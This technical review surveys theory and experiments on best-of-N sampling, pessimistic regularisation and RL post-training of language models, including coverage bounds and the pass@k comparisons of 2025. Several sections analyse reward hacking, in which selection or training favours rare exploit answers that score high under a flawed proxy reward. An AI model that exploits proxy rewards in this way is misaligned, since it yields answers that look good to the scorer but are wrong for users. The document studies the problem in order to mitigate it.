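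A better proof wouldn't remove this problem, because for every N there is a task with a small C on which best-of-N falls short by order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms. If N is below ε^(−2/3), no method could find good enough answers to that task in so few draws. If N is larger, the task has a rare exploit. A user therefore can't choose a safe N from C and ε alone. But the theorem, as worded, allows the bad task to depend on N, so it doesn't rule out doing better by tuning N on the task.

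Best-of-N has a better guarantee when the uniform coverage coefficient C∞ is small. The first term becomes e^(−N/C∞), so about C∞·log(1/ε) draws are enough, and the shortfall is of order √(C∞·ε²·log(1/ε)). This matches the lower bound's dependence on ε, apart from the logarithm. In the example, C∞ is also 1,000, and the formula gives about 5,800 draws, for an accuracy of 94.1 percent. The guarantee is weak when C∞ is much larger than C, which Huang and colleagues expect to be the usual case.

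### Separating the search from the restraint

N does two jobs in best-of-N. A large N finds good answers, and a small N limits how far selection departs from the base model. The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, gives the second job to a separate parameter β. It aims for the policy π that maximises

mean proxy reward − β·(C_π − 1)/2,

where C_π is the average coverage coefficient of π itself. The penalty (C_π − 1)/2 is, with their scaling, the χ² divergence of π from the base model. It charges the policy for the same quantity that determined how much the proxy error could matter. Reinforcement-learning theorists call this kind of caution pessimism in the face of uncertainty.

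The solution has a simple form. Each answer's probability is

π_base(y) · max{(r̂(y) − λ)/β, 0},

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below λ are never returned, and the others gain probability in proportion to their lead over λ.

Nobody can compute this distribution directly, but the algorithm samples from a close approximation to it:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
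2. Sort the scores and find the λ for which the average of max{(r̂ − λ)/β, 0} over the N answers is 1.
3. Compute the largest possible weight, M = (R − λ)/β, where R is the highest score the proxy can give.
4. Draw N more answers and go through them one by one, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by M.
5. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return one further draw.

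The theoretical choice of β is √(ε²/C), which is 0.0001 in the example. λ is then about 0.89. Honest answers get a weight of 989 and the exploit gets 1,089. The exploit's slightly higher score gives it only a slightly higher weight, and the algorithm returns an honest answer 98.9 percent of the time. Step 4 takes about 1,100 draws on average to accept an answer. With batches of 100,000, the algorithm's accuracy is still about 98.9 percent, compared with 37 percent for best-of-N.

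The algorithm can make an answer at most roughly R/β times as likely as it is under the base model, whatever N is. It uses only the scores, not the probabilities of individual answers, so it doesn't reject an answer for being improbable, as every long answer is.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee is that the shortfall is at most a constant times

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β,

once N exceeds a constant times (1/β)·log(1/(βε)). N appears only in this condition, so extra draws can't make the guarantee worse. With β = √(ε²/C) all three terms are equal, and the result matches the lower bound up to a constant. Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic", but they note that performance can still dip as N grows if it starts out better than the guarantee.

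This method needs somewhat more samples than best-of-N. For a fixed C, the number of draws grows as 1/ε instead of ε^(−2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues show that any method with the optimal guarantee needs at least order 1/ε draws. KL regularisation is a more familiar penalty, but its weights are exponential in r̂/β, so rejection sampling could need exponentially many draws. Earlier work by some of the same researchers also showed that in some cases no choice of β gives the KL version the optimal guarantee.

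The user still has to choose β without knowing C or ε. In the example, accuracy is at least 98 percent for any β between 0.00001 and 0.001. It drops to about 10 percent at β = 0.01, where most returned answers are ordinary wrong ones, and to zero at β = 0.0000001, where all are exploits.

### What happens with real reward models

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers per problem from several small models and subsampled them to simulate different values of N. They scored the answers with four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy, relative to a single draw from the base model, for the smallest reward model (OASST, 1.4 billion parameters) and the largest (ARMO-RM, built on Llama-3-8B). The best-of-N results use N = 8,192.

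| Base model | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With OASST, selecting from many samples made every model less accurate than no selection. Accuracy first rose with N and then fell, as in the example. With ARMO-RM, large N did not cause this harm, and pessimism improved accuracy less than best-of-N did, especially for Mistral-7B. The contrast was similar for Mistral-7B on the harder MATH problems. With OASST, best-of-N lowered its accuracy by 20 percent, while pessimism raised it by 10 percent. With ARMO-RM, best-of-N raised it by 102 percent and pessimism by 91 percent.

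Score distributions on one GSM8K problem suggest why. ARMO-RM gave at least one correct answer a higher score than any wrong answer, so best-of-N would always pick a correct answer once N was large enough. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism can be too conservative when the proxy already underestimates the true reward.

The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because the researchers report it at the best β for each case but fix N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They say the two methods perform about equally when N is well chosen. They attribute this to the tasks having only right and wrong answers, so C∞ can equal C, and best-of-N then already has a near-optimal guarantee. They also tried AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests where answers vary in quality, but with 128 prompts and a noisy evaluator they couldn't tell which method was better.

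Later measurements show the same rise and fall. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, used 512 answers to each of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems from three base models. The score of the selected answer rose with N, but accuracy peaked and then declined. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports a rise and fall on GSM8K. But both papers use the same set of school arithmetic problems, and Schweisthal and colleagues used a reward model from OpenAssistant, the project that also produced OASST. These results show that the decline occurs with weak reward models. They don't show how common it is with strong ones, and the ARMO-RM results suggest that any decline may start well beyond N = 8,192.

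### Judging answers by comparison

So far, success has been measured by expected true reward, and a proxy's accuracy by its squared error. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that neither measure fits tasks like dialogue or creative writing. Nobody observes a numerical true reward for a poem. Instead, people or a strong model choose the better of two answers, and developers train most reward models on these preferences. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every proxy score by ten changes the error a great deal but doesn't change which answers best-of-N returns.

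They therefore measure a method by its win-rate, the probability that its answer beats a fresh draw from the base model, with a tie counting as half. They measure the proxy by its pairwise error ε_pw, the average disagreement between the proxy and the true reward over pairs of base-model answers. A reversed preference counts as 1, and a tie under only one of the two rewards counts as one half. In the example, ε_pw is about 0.00001, mostly because the proxy ranks the exploit above ordinary wrong answers that are no worse.

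Coverage enters through a relative of the coverage profile. Let E_M be the excess of the comparator's probability over M times the base model's, added up over all answers where there is an excess. It is never larger than Cov_M. Sriraman and Block prove that the win-rate of best-of-N falls short of the comparator's by at most a constant times

N·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N/log(1/ε_pw).

As M grows, M·ε rises and E_M falls, as in the bound for expected reward. But here tuned best-of-N is as good as any method, up to a logarithmic factor. For any method, there is a task with pairwise error at most ε on which the shortfall is at least of the order of the minimum of M·ε + E_M over M. This lower bound assumes that no single answer has positive probability under the base model, an idealisation that is reasonable for long texts. Sriraman and Block also show that around M draws can be necessary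 even with a perfect proxy, so best-of-N doesn't waste computation either.

Too large an N still does harm because the first term grows with N. The proposed remedy is to maximise the mean proxy reward minus R·E_M, where R is again the highest possible score and E_M now measures the chosen policy's excess over the base model. The solution is the base model restricted to the top 1/M of its answers by proxy score. In practice, the user draws N answers, keeps the top N/M by proxy score (rounded up), and returns one at random. When N is no larger than M, this is ordinary best-of-N. The bound on the shortfall is a constant times E_M + M·ε_pw + 1/N, which never gets worse as N grows.

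In the example with M = 2,000 and 100,000 draws, the rule keeps 50 answers. On average, one is an exploit and the rest are honest, so the rule is right about 98 percent of the time. Its accuracy is the same at a million draws. The user still has to tune M, just as they had to tune N before. With unlimited draws, accuracy is 50 percent at M = 500, 90 percent at M = 10,000, and zero at M = 100,000, where only exploits are left.

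### Why the two results are compatible

Sriraman and Block prove that the χ² method can be arbitrarily worse than their top-fraction rule when win-rate is the measure. For any factor C, there is a task on which the χ² method's shortfall, even with the best β, is at least C times the top-fraction rule's shortfall with the best M.

Such a gap can arise if honest answers in the example score 0.01 instead of 0.99, while the exploit still scores 1 and the other answers 0. This change does not alter the order of the answers. The table shows each rule's accuracy at its best setting, with as many draws as the two regularised rules need.

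| Rule | Honest answers score 0.99 | Honest answers score 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| InferenceTimePessimism | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The χ² method weights answers by the size of their scores, so the exploit now gets a hundred times the weight of an honest answer, which cancels out the honest answers being a hundred times more probable. The other two rules use only the order of the scores, so the change doesn't affect them.

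The theorem of Huang and colleagues still holds here. The proxy now understates every honest answer by 0.99, which raises ε² from 0.00001 to about 0.001. That makes √(C·ε²) about 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the shortfall is at most about 1, which is uninformative. This proxy is therefore bad by their measure, ε², even though its pairwise error is unchanged.

Best-of-N is optimal for win-rate in the theorem's sense, which ignores a logarithmic factor, but its shortfall in the table is more than five times that of the top-fraction rule. It needs several thousand draws to be reasonably sure of finding an honest answer, and each additional draw could be an exploit.

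A method can also do well on win-rate and badly on expected reward. According to Sriraman and Block, the lower bounds for expected reward rely on answers that are rare under the base model but contribute a lot of reward. Suppose typical answers are worth 0.5. An answer worth 0.6 and an answer worth 1 both beat them every time, so a method that always returns the first has the same win-rate as one that always returns the second, but its expected reward is 0.4 lower. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small shortfall in expected reward.

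If true rewards are only 0 or 1, the shortfall in win-rate is exactly half the shortfall in accuracy, so the two measures agree, and both papers conclude that a well-tuned N is close to optimal. Results on benchmarks that check only the final answer, such as GSM8K and MATH, therefore can't show which analysis is more useful. For graded tasks, the choice of measure depends on what the user wants. Expected reward makes sense for optimising a program's running time, because doubling the speed is worth more than improving it slightly. Win-rate makes more sense for essays, which may have no numerical true reward. Sriraman and Block give proofs but no experiments, so how well their rule works with real reward models is still unknown.

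### Choosing N, and changing the score

Anyone who keeps using best-of-N needs to find the N at which true reward peaks, which Khalaf and colleagues call the hacking threshold. They replace each proxy score with its rank among the base model's answers, from 0 to 1. Best-of-N then selects rank u with density N·u^(N−1), so for a given N the expected true reward depends only on the average true reward at each rank. In the example, answers ranked from 0.99899 to 0.99999 are correct and all others are wrong, which gives the formula at the start of this section.

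They state a theorem that expected true reward, as a function of N, either moves in one direction or has a single turning point, which would make the best N easy to find. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose that correct answers occupy proxy-score ranks 0.99 to 0.999 and those above 0.99999, and that all other answers are wrong. Accuracy is then about 70 percent at N = 230, under 6 percent at N = 5,000 and 63 percent at N = 100,000, so it has two turning points. The claim holds for best-of-N if answer quality rises and then falls with the proxy score, which may be the common case. A user who stops increasing N at the first peak is relying on that assumption.

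Their algorithm HedgeTune finds the threshold from a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards. It can also tune two variants of best-of-N. Soft best-of-N picks an answer from the pool at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ·r̂), so answers with nearly equal scores have similar chances. (The user sets this λ, which is not the constant from the χ² method.) If a pool of 100,000 draws contains 100 honest answers and one exploit, soft best-of-N with λ = 20 picks an honest answer about 99 percent of the time. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers, one plus a Poisson variable, and returns the best. With rank-transformed scores, it nearly matches the ideal KL-regularised policy, and their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 at equal proxy reward. Best-of-Poisson doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself, because a large Poisson mean causes the same decline as a large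 N.

True rewards are expensive if people have to supply them. Schweisthal and colleagues need only one per prompt, from logs of the base model's ordinary use. When ties are negligible, best-of-N returns an answer of rank u about N·u^(N−1) times as often as the base model does. They can estimate the rank by scoring fresh samples, without access to the model's probabilities, and then reweight the logged rewards by this factor to estimate how best-of-N would perform at each N. To reduce noise, they start from a fitted model of the true reward and use the logged data to correct it.

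One of their two selection rules picks the N with the highest estimated true reward. The other rule is more cautious. For each candidate N, it computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single draw, then picks the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is positive. With enough data, this rule does no worse on average over prompts than the base model, with high probability.

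Any such method has trouble with very rare exploits. The weights N·u^(N−1) are so uneven that n logged rewards carry about as much information as 2n/N equally weighted ones. For N = 1,000 and 10,000 logged answers, that is about 20. If every prompt were like the one in the example, there would also be a 90 percent chance that 10,000 logged answers included no exploits. The confidence bounds are valid only for large samples, and a log with no exploits is effectively too small for them to be reliable.

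Other remedies change the score rather than the selection rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes two. One averages the scores of several reward models, so that an answer needs a high score from most of them. The other subtracts a penalty where the reward estimate is uncertain. Averaging helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes, but if they all learned to overrate long and repetitive answers, the average will overrate those answers too. Eisenstein and others state in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

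*From Curiosity to Caution* criticises rules that favour answers typical of the base model, including the one by Huang and colleagues, because they can exclude better answers that are slightly unusual. The criticism is partly right, because a limit of M on over-representation holds any answer with probability q to at most M·q of the output, whether it is an exploit or correct. If the only correct answers in the example had a total probability of 0.00001 and the proxy ranked them first, the top-fraction rule with M = 2,000 would return one just 2 percent of the time, however many samples it drew, while best-of-N with 100,000 draws would succeed 63 percent of the time. The proxy scores are the same whether the top-ranked answers are exploits or correct, so a user needs information about the true reward to know which rule to apply.

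## Does the base model's coverage limit reinforcement learning in principle?

Best-of-N draws every answer from the same base model, while reinforcement learning draws from a model that changes with each update. An answer too rare to find at the start of training may therefore become common later. Theorists have worked out what the base model needs for this to happen, mostly assuming that the reward is exact.

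### The learning signal

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, moves the model's parameters in the direction

average of r(y)·∇log π(y | x) over the sampled answers,

where ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in which the log-probability of y rises fastest. With a reward of 0 or 1, wrong answers contribute nothing. If a batch contains no correct answer, the estimated gradient is exactly zero and the model stays as it was. On a prompt with success probability p, the first non-zero contribution takes 1/p samples on average. As Huang and colleagues point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, the relevant p is that of the current model, which may be better or worse than the base model's.

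Larger batches would not fully solve the problem, because the exact gradient is small too. Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of a correct answer, controls the success rate p on a prompt. The gradient is then p(1 − p), or about 0.001 when p = 0.001. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, raising p to one half takes about 1,000 steps from p = 0.001 and about 110 from p = 0.01. GRPO's extra weight on rare correct answers speeds this up by a constant factor, but the expected update is still proportional to p while correct answers are rare.

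*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a direct test. The experimenters fine-tuned one copy of a base model to make a particular quotation more likely and another to make it less likely, then trained both copies and the unmodified model with a sparse reward for producing it. The more-likely copy learned quickly, but the other two models failed. The paper also reports that, with the sparse reward, success rates were 85.9 percent for the more-likely copy, 10.2 percent for the unmodified model and zero for the less-likely copy, compared with 26.6, 3.9 and zero percent without any reward. By these figures the unmodified model improved, which fits the calculation above, where a low p slows learning but only a p close to zero stops it within a realistic budget.

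### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of strength β, training aims to maximise

mean of r(y) − β·KL(π, π_base).

Since KL(π, π_base) is the mean of log(π(y)/π_base(y)), the two terms combine into −β times the mean of

log[π(y) / (π_base(y)·exp(r(y)/β))].

Let Z be the sum of π_base(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z turns these products into a probability distribution, π_β(y) = π_base(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, and the objective becomes

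β·log Z − β·KL(π, π_β).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the unique optimum. This optimum multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the result.

If rewards are 0 or 1, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the proportions among the correct answers unchanged. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, which raises a success probability of 0.001 to 0.96 and one of 0.000001 to 0.02. On this account, reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, and an answer with probability zero stays at zero whatever β is.

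Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, which weakens the argument. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a bound of 1/π_base(y) on how much the penalised optimum can multiply an answer's probability, which means only that the new probability can't exceed 1. With β = 0.0008, the optimum would almost always give a correct answer whose base probability was 10^−500. No training run would ever sample such an answer, and the formula for the optimum doesn't show whether training can reach it.

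Without a KL penalty, the objective doesn't depend on the base model, so every policy that gives only correct answers is optimal, including policies that rely on answers the base model almost never gives. The base model still matters because training starts from it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that first chooses a reasoning strategy from a fixed list and then writes an answer. Without the penalty, training collapses onto the valid strategies with the highest initial probability. A softmax with one parameter per answer shows why. The gradient for a correct answer's parameter is the answer's probability times the current failure rate, so a correct answer with probability 0.02 gains faster than one with probability 0.01, and the gap widens. In this analysis, even a vanishingly small penalty prevents the collapse, and the favoured strategies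 keep their original proportions relative to one another.

The reference model in the penalty can also change during training. If a developer periodically replaces it with the current model, then after t rounds of exact optimization the policy is proportional to π_base(y)·exp(t·r(y)/β), so ten rounds with β = 1 give the same policy as one round with β = 0.1. Even a strong penalty therefore puts no fixed limit on how far the policy can move from the base model. Huang and colleagues prove that with such resets, a simplified version of PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives, gets close to the maximum reward with a number of samples and gradient steps polynomial in the base model's response coverage. Plain REINFORCE has no such guarantee, because it can suffer coverage collapse during training.

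The formula for the optimum also treats every prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. In the analysis by Cheng and colleagues, if training multiplies the odds of one strategy over another by some factor on one prompt, it multiplies those odds on a new prompt by the same factor raised to a power, which measures how much the two prompts' features overlap. Suppose training raises the valid one of two strategies from 1 percent to 90 percent on one prompt, which multiplies its odds by 891. On a new prompt with an overlap of 1, the same strategy would rise from 0.01 percent to 8 percent. A second training prompt of this kind would raise it to 99 percent, even if nobody had sampled a correct answer to the new prompt. If the new prompt needs the other strategy, the same transfer makes a correct answer less likely.

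### Counting draws and rewards separately

Foster and colleagues ask how many samples and rewards a learner needs. In their framework, the learner can access the model only through a sampling oracle, which takes a prompt and returns one answer with its features, a list of d numbers. The weak version of the oracle samples answers from the base model, while the strong version samples from any policy the learner specifies. The learner can also submit answers to a reward oracle, such as a person or a proof checker. The framework counts samples and rewards separately, using the number of samples as a proxy for computation.

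The policies have the linear softmax form

π_θ(y | x) proportional to π_base(y | x)·exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β),

where φ(x, y) stands for the features and ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ is their sum weighted by the adjustable parameters θ. This is the formula for the penalised optimum with a linear estimate in place of the reward. The learner succeeds if its policy comes within ε of the best possible value of the penalised objective.

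The main lower bound, in its informal version, is that any algorithm in this framework needs at least on the order of

min{C∞, exp(R_max/β)}

draws, where R_max is the largest possible reward. C∞ is the uniform coverage coefficient over all prompts, which Foster and colleagues write as C_cov, and the comparator is the penalised optimum. C∞ can't exceed exp(R_max/β), because the optimum never multiplies a probability by more than that. The table shows what this means for one prompt with a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.05.

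| Base probability of a correct answer | Probability under the optimum | C∞ | Objective lost by keeping the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9998% | 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 1 in a million | 99.8% | 998,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 in a billion | 33% | 327 million | 0.02 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.05% | 485 million | 0.00002 |

In the first two rows, finding the answer is valuable and takes about 1/p draws. In the last row, the answer is so rare that the penalty for making it common would outweigh the reward, so a learner can ignore it and do almost as well.

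In the proof, only one of Y possible answers is good. The base model nearly always gives a useless answer and occasionally gives the good one. The good answer's features form an unknown direction in d dimensions, and the features of every other answer are zero. A learner can draw from the base model until the good answer appears. It can also guess parameters θ that might make the good answer common, but the inner product of a random guess with the unknown direction exceeds β with probability at most about e^(−β²d/2). A guess with a smaller inner product raises the odds of the good answer by less than a factor of three. Finally, the learner can submit answers for rewards without drawing them, but finding the good answer this way takes a number of rewards proportional to Y.

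The formal theorem is weaker than the informal version. For rewards up to 1, it states that an algorithm that works on all tasks with C∞ up to some limit C* needs either at least Y/8 rewards or draws of order

min{e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C*}.

With β = 0.05 and d = 8,000, the first two terms are both about 22,000. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound of about 1,000 draws when C* is 1,000, but only about 22,000 when C* is a million.

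### Few rewards, but a hard search

The number of rewards needed has no such lower bound in this framework. Online DPO, a common training method, draws two answers from the current policy in each round, gets feedback on both, and refits the policy. It explores passively, learning about a rare good answer only if it happens to draw one. In the worst case, the number of rewards it needs therefore grows with C∞, as does the number of draws.

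Xie, Foster and others proposed an alternative, XPO, in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024). It adds a term to the fitting step that favours policies under which the comparison answers from earlier rounds are improbable, so among policies that fit the feedback so far, the learner prefers one that tries something different. For linear softmax policies, Foster and colleagues give a bound of order d²/ε² on the number of rewards, up to logarithms, however poor the coverage is. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 rewards. Online DPO can need on the order of a million rewards when the optimal policy gives an answer a million times as often as the base model does.

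This small number of rewards is enough because the reward is linear in the features, so the learner has only d unknown numbers to estimate. Once it has rewards for answers in every relevant direction, it can predict the reward of an answer that nobody has submitted. Finding the policy to try next is the difficult part. XPO's extra term contains the probability of an answer under each candidate policy, and in the linear softmax form that probability depends on the features of all possible answers. The optimisation problem is also nonconvex, and there is no known polynomial-time method for solving it.

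In this framework, then, poor coverage increases the computation required but not the amount of feedback. The distinction matters most when feedback is expensive, for example when mathematicians have to read each proof. In RLVR, computing a reward often takes much less computation than generating a long answer, so having to draw about C∞ answers is the more serious constraint.

Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm needs only polynomially many rewards and draws from the base model when coverage is good. In its first phase, it draws many pairs of answers from the base model and collects rewards for a pair only when the difference between the two answers' features points in a direction that earlier pairs covered poorly. Since d-dimensional features allow only a limited number of such directions, the number of rewards stays bounded however many pairs it draws. In the second phase,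 it fits a linear reward model, uses rejection sampling to reweight draws from the base model by the exponential of the estimated reward, and collects rewards on the results to refit the model. It ignores the estimate wherever the first phase provided too little information.

When R_max is 1, the number of rewards is of order d²/(β·min{ε, β}), which doesn't depend on C∞. The number of draws is of order C∞/β² times the square of the number of rewards. With d = 10, β = ε = 0.05 and C∞ = 1,000, these formulas give 40,000 rewards and about 6 × 10^14 draws, ignoring constants and logarithms. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the polynomial can be improved. The final policy also needs up to about C∞ further draws from the base model for each answer, rather than being a network that answers well in one draw.

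### Why a better training objective is not enough

XPO is designed to explore through its training objective alone. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm "proper" if every answer it submits for a reward is a plain draw from some policy π_θ. Any method that computes its next policy by minimising a loss and then samples from that policy is proper. SpannerSampling is not, because it filters draws from the base model before submitting them.

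If the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no proper algorithm can both use a polynomial number of rewards and run in polynomial time, even if the running time may grow polynomially with exp(1/β) and hence with coverage. The hypothesis is a widely believed conjecture that solving a certain kind of logic puzzle takes exponential time, even for algorithms that use randomness. The proof turns such a puzzle into a training task. Each answer corresponds to a clause of a formula, and θ corresponds to an assignment of true and false to the formula's variables. Unless θ satisfies many clauses, π_θ gives almost all its probability to a blank answer that carries no information, so finding a policy worth sampling from is as hard as solving the puzzle.

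The theorem is consistent with the guarantee that Huang and colleagues prove for PPO with resets. Their algorithm is proper, but it collects a reward for every sample, so the amount of feedback it uses also grows with the base model's coverage. That may be acceptable when rewards are easy to obtain.

### When feedback also depends on coverage

In the hidden-answer task, a learner can identify the good answer from its features before querying the reward, so one query may be enough. The learner can't do this when the reward is a pass-or-fail check on a long derivation and the features don't predict which answers will pass.

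Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a case in which each prompt has exactly one correct answer and only that answer earns a reward. They describe the base model by its likelihood quantile at level ε, which is the probability it gives the correct answer on a prompt harder than all but a fraction ε of prompts. In the earlier example of easy and hard prompts, this quantile is 0.001 for any ε below one half. To reduce its error to ε, a learner needs a number of reward evaluations proportional to 1 divided by the quantile, up to logarithmic factors. Coverage therefore sets a minimum on the feedback needed in this setting, and a variant of policy gradient nearly achieves that minimum. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) contains a similar but simpler result. When only complete answers receive rewards and the learner can't look inside the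 reward function, it needs, in the worst case, a number of reward evaluations proportional to the coverage coefficient of the whole answer.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that pretraining can't always improve the quantile without many labelled examples. Let k be the number of possible tokens and N the length of the answer. In the worst case, with too few labelled examples, the quantile at ε is no better than k^(−N), its value for a model that picks every token uniformly at random. With substantially more examples, pretraining alone reduces the error to about ε. Reinforcement learning can then make the model reliable on prompts it sometimes gets right, but lowering the overall error much further takes exponentially many reward checks.

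In this worst case, the remaining prompts are practically hopeless. But real base models have intermediate success rates on many prompts, as the repeated-sampling results on MATH showed, and those are the prompts where outcome rewards can work.

### Searching one step at a time

All of these sample counts depend on the probability of a complete answer. If an answer consists of H steps and the base model takes the right step with probabilities p₁, …, p_H, finding a complete correct answer takes 1/(p₁ × … × p_H) draws on average. If the learner can tell after each step whether it was right, and can return to the last correct point to try again, the expected number of attempts at individual steps is only 1/p₁ + … + 1/p_H.

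| Probability of the right step | Draws of whole answers | Attempts at single steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at each of 10 steps | 1,024 | 20 |
| 0.5 at each of 20 steps | about 1 million | 40 |
| 0.1 at each of 10 steps | 10 billion | 100 |
| 0.9 at nine steps, 0.001 at one | about 2,600 | 1,010 |

Token-level search greatly reduces the sampling needed to find a long answer when the difficulty is spread over many steps. The reduction is small in the last row, where a single step accounts for most of the difficulty, because the search still depends on sampling an idea that the base model almost never produces.

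Foster and colleagues define a token-level coverage coefficient as the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the base model's for any next token, given any preceding text. This coefficient can be 2 even when the coefficient for a whole answer of H tokens is 2^H. Their multi-turn version of SpannerSampling restarts from earlier points in an answer and learns the final step first, then works backwards. A step can be a single token or a longer unit, such as a lemma in a proof. The number of draws the algorithm needs is polynomial in the token-level coefficient.

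The multi-turn algorithm receives rewards only for complete answers, so it has to estimate how promising each partial answer is. It can do this because of an extra assumption that the optimal policy is linear softmax at every token. Linear rewards don't guarantee that the assumption holds, since the value of a token depends on everything that might follow it.

A checker that judges partial answers provides this information directly. With such a process reward, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu reduce the worst-case number of reward checks from scaling with k^N to scaling with about N·k, where k is the number of possible tokens and N is the answer's length in tokens. For ten possible tokens and a 20-token answer, that is a reduction from 10^20 to 200, ignoring factors common to both cases.

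The judgments have to be accurate, though. Suppose the base model takes the right step half the time, and a checker passes every right step but also a tenth of the wrong ones. A step that passes is then right 91 percent of the time. If later checks never expose an earlier mistake, the chance that all steps are right is 15 percent after 20 steps and 0.007 percent after 100. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that the time needed can still grow exponentially with length when the learner has only an approximate reward model for partial answers.

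### What frozen features leave out

The algorithms of Foster and colleagues, the PPO guarantee, and the analyses by Cheng and colleagues and by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu all assume fixed features, which corresponds to training only the last layer of a network. Foster and colleagues defend this simplification by citing 2023 work suggesting that fine-tuning a deep model can behave approximately this way. That work predates the long RLVR runs central to the present dispute.

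Ordinary reinforcement learning can change every layer, including the features, which affects the transfer between prompts described earlier. With frozen features, pretraining fixes the overlap between an easy prompt and a hard one. If that fixed overlap is zero, training on the easy prompt cannot change the odds on the hard one. If training changes the features so that the overlap becomes 1, the same success on the easy prompt could multiply those odds by 891. Changing the features could also create harmful overlaps, and none of these theorems predicts which will happen.

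Making the features trainable would not remove the lower bound in the hidden-answer task, because nothing except the answer itself reveals where it is. But that task and the one built from the logic puzzle each have only one prompt, so neither offers easier problems to learn from. The theorems show that some tasks are out of reach without coverage. A hard mathematics problem is like those tasks if its solution is unrelated to anything the model can already do. If the solution combines techniques that earn reward on easier problems, training on those problems may raise its probability before the model has ever sampled it. This is one possible explanation for later experiments in which trained models exceed the base model's pass@k. Foster and colleagues suggest that how to extend their algorithms to nonlinear policies may be the most important question their work leaves open.

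## What did the pass@k comparisons of 2025 find, and is pass@k a fair test?

The theorems don't settle whether ordinary RLVR makes rare correct answers common or only makes fairly common ones more reliable. In 2025 several groups tested this by drawing hundreds or thousands of answers per problem from a model before and after RLVR and comparing pass@k. If the trained model had learned to solve problems the base model couldn't, it should keep its lead at every k that is practical to test. If training had only sharpened the base model's distribution, the base model should catch up as k grows.

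Under ideal sharpening, the base model would catch up with the trained model in pass@k as k grows, but never overtake it. Wu and colleagues prove that the optimal policy under a KL penalty can't lower pass@k at any k, because it makes correct answers at least as likely as before on every prompt. So if a base model clearly overtakes its trained version, that is evidence that training made correct answers to some problems rarer.

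### The comparisons by Yue and colleagues

Yue and colleagues published the best-known comparison in April 2025. It covered several model families and three kinds of task. The 2024 DeepSeekMath paper had reported a similar pattern for one model and two benchmarks.

| Task | Models before RLVR | Source of the RLVR models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
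| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Their own training on Geometry3K | MathVista, MathVision |

In the mathematics row, RLVR started directly from a pretrained model. In the other two rows, "base model" means the already fine-tuned model that RLVR started from.

Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. The researchers sampled at temperature 0.6 with nucleus sampling at 95 percent and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer. Base models often format their answers badly under these conditions, which lowers their accuracy at small k. The largest k was 128 on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others, such as AIME 2024, a US school competition with 30 problems a year. The researchers drew only as many samples as the largest k, so at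 the right-hand end of each curve the unbiased estimator for each problem is 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise. The argument depends on this end of the curve, which is also the noisiest part.

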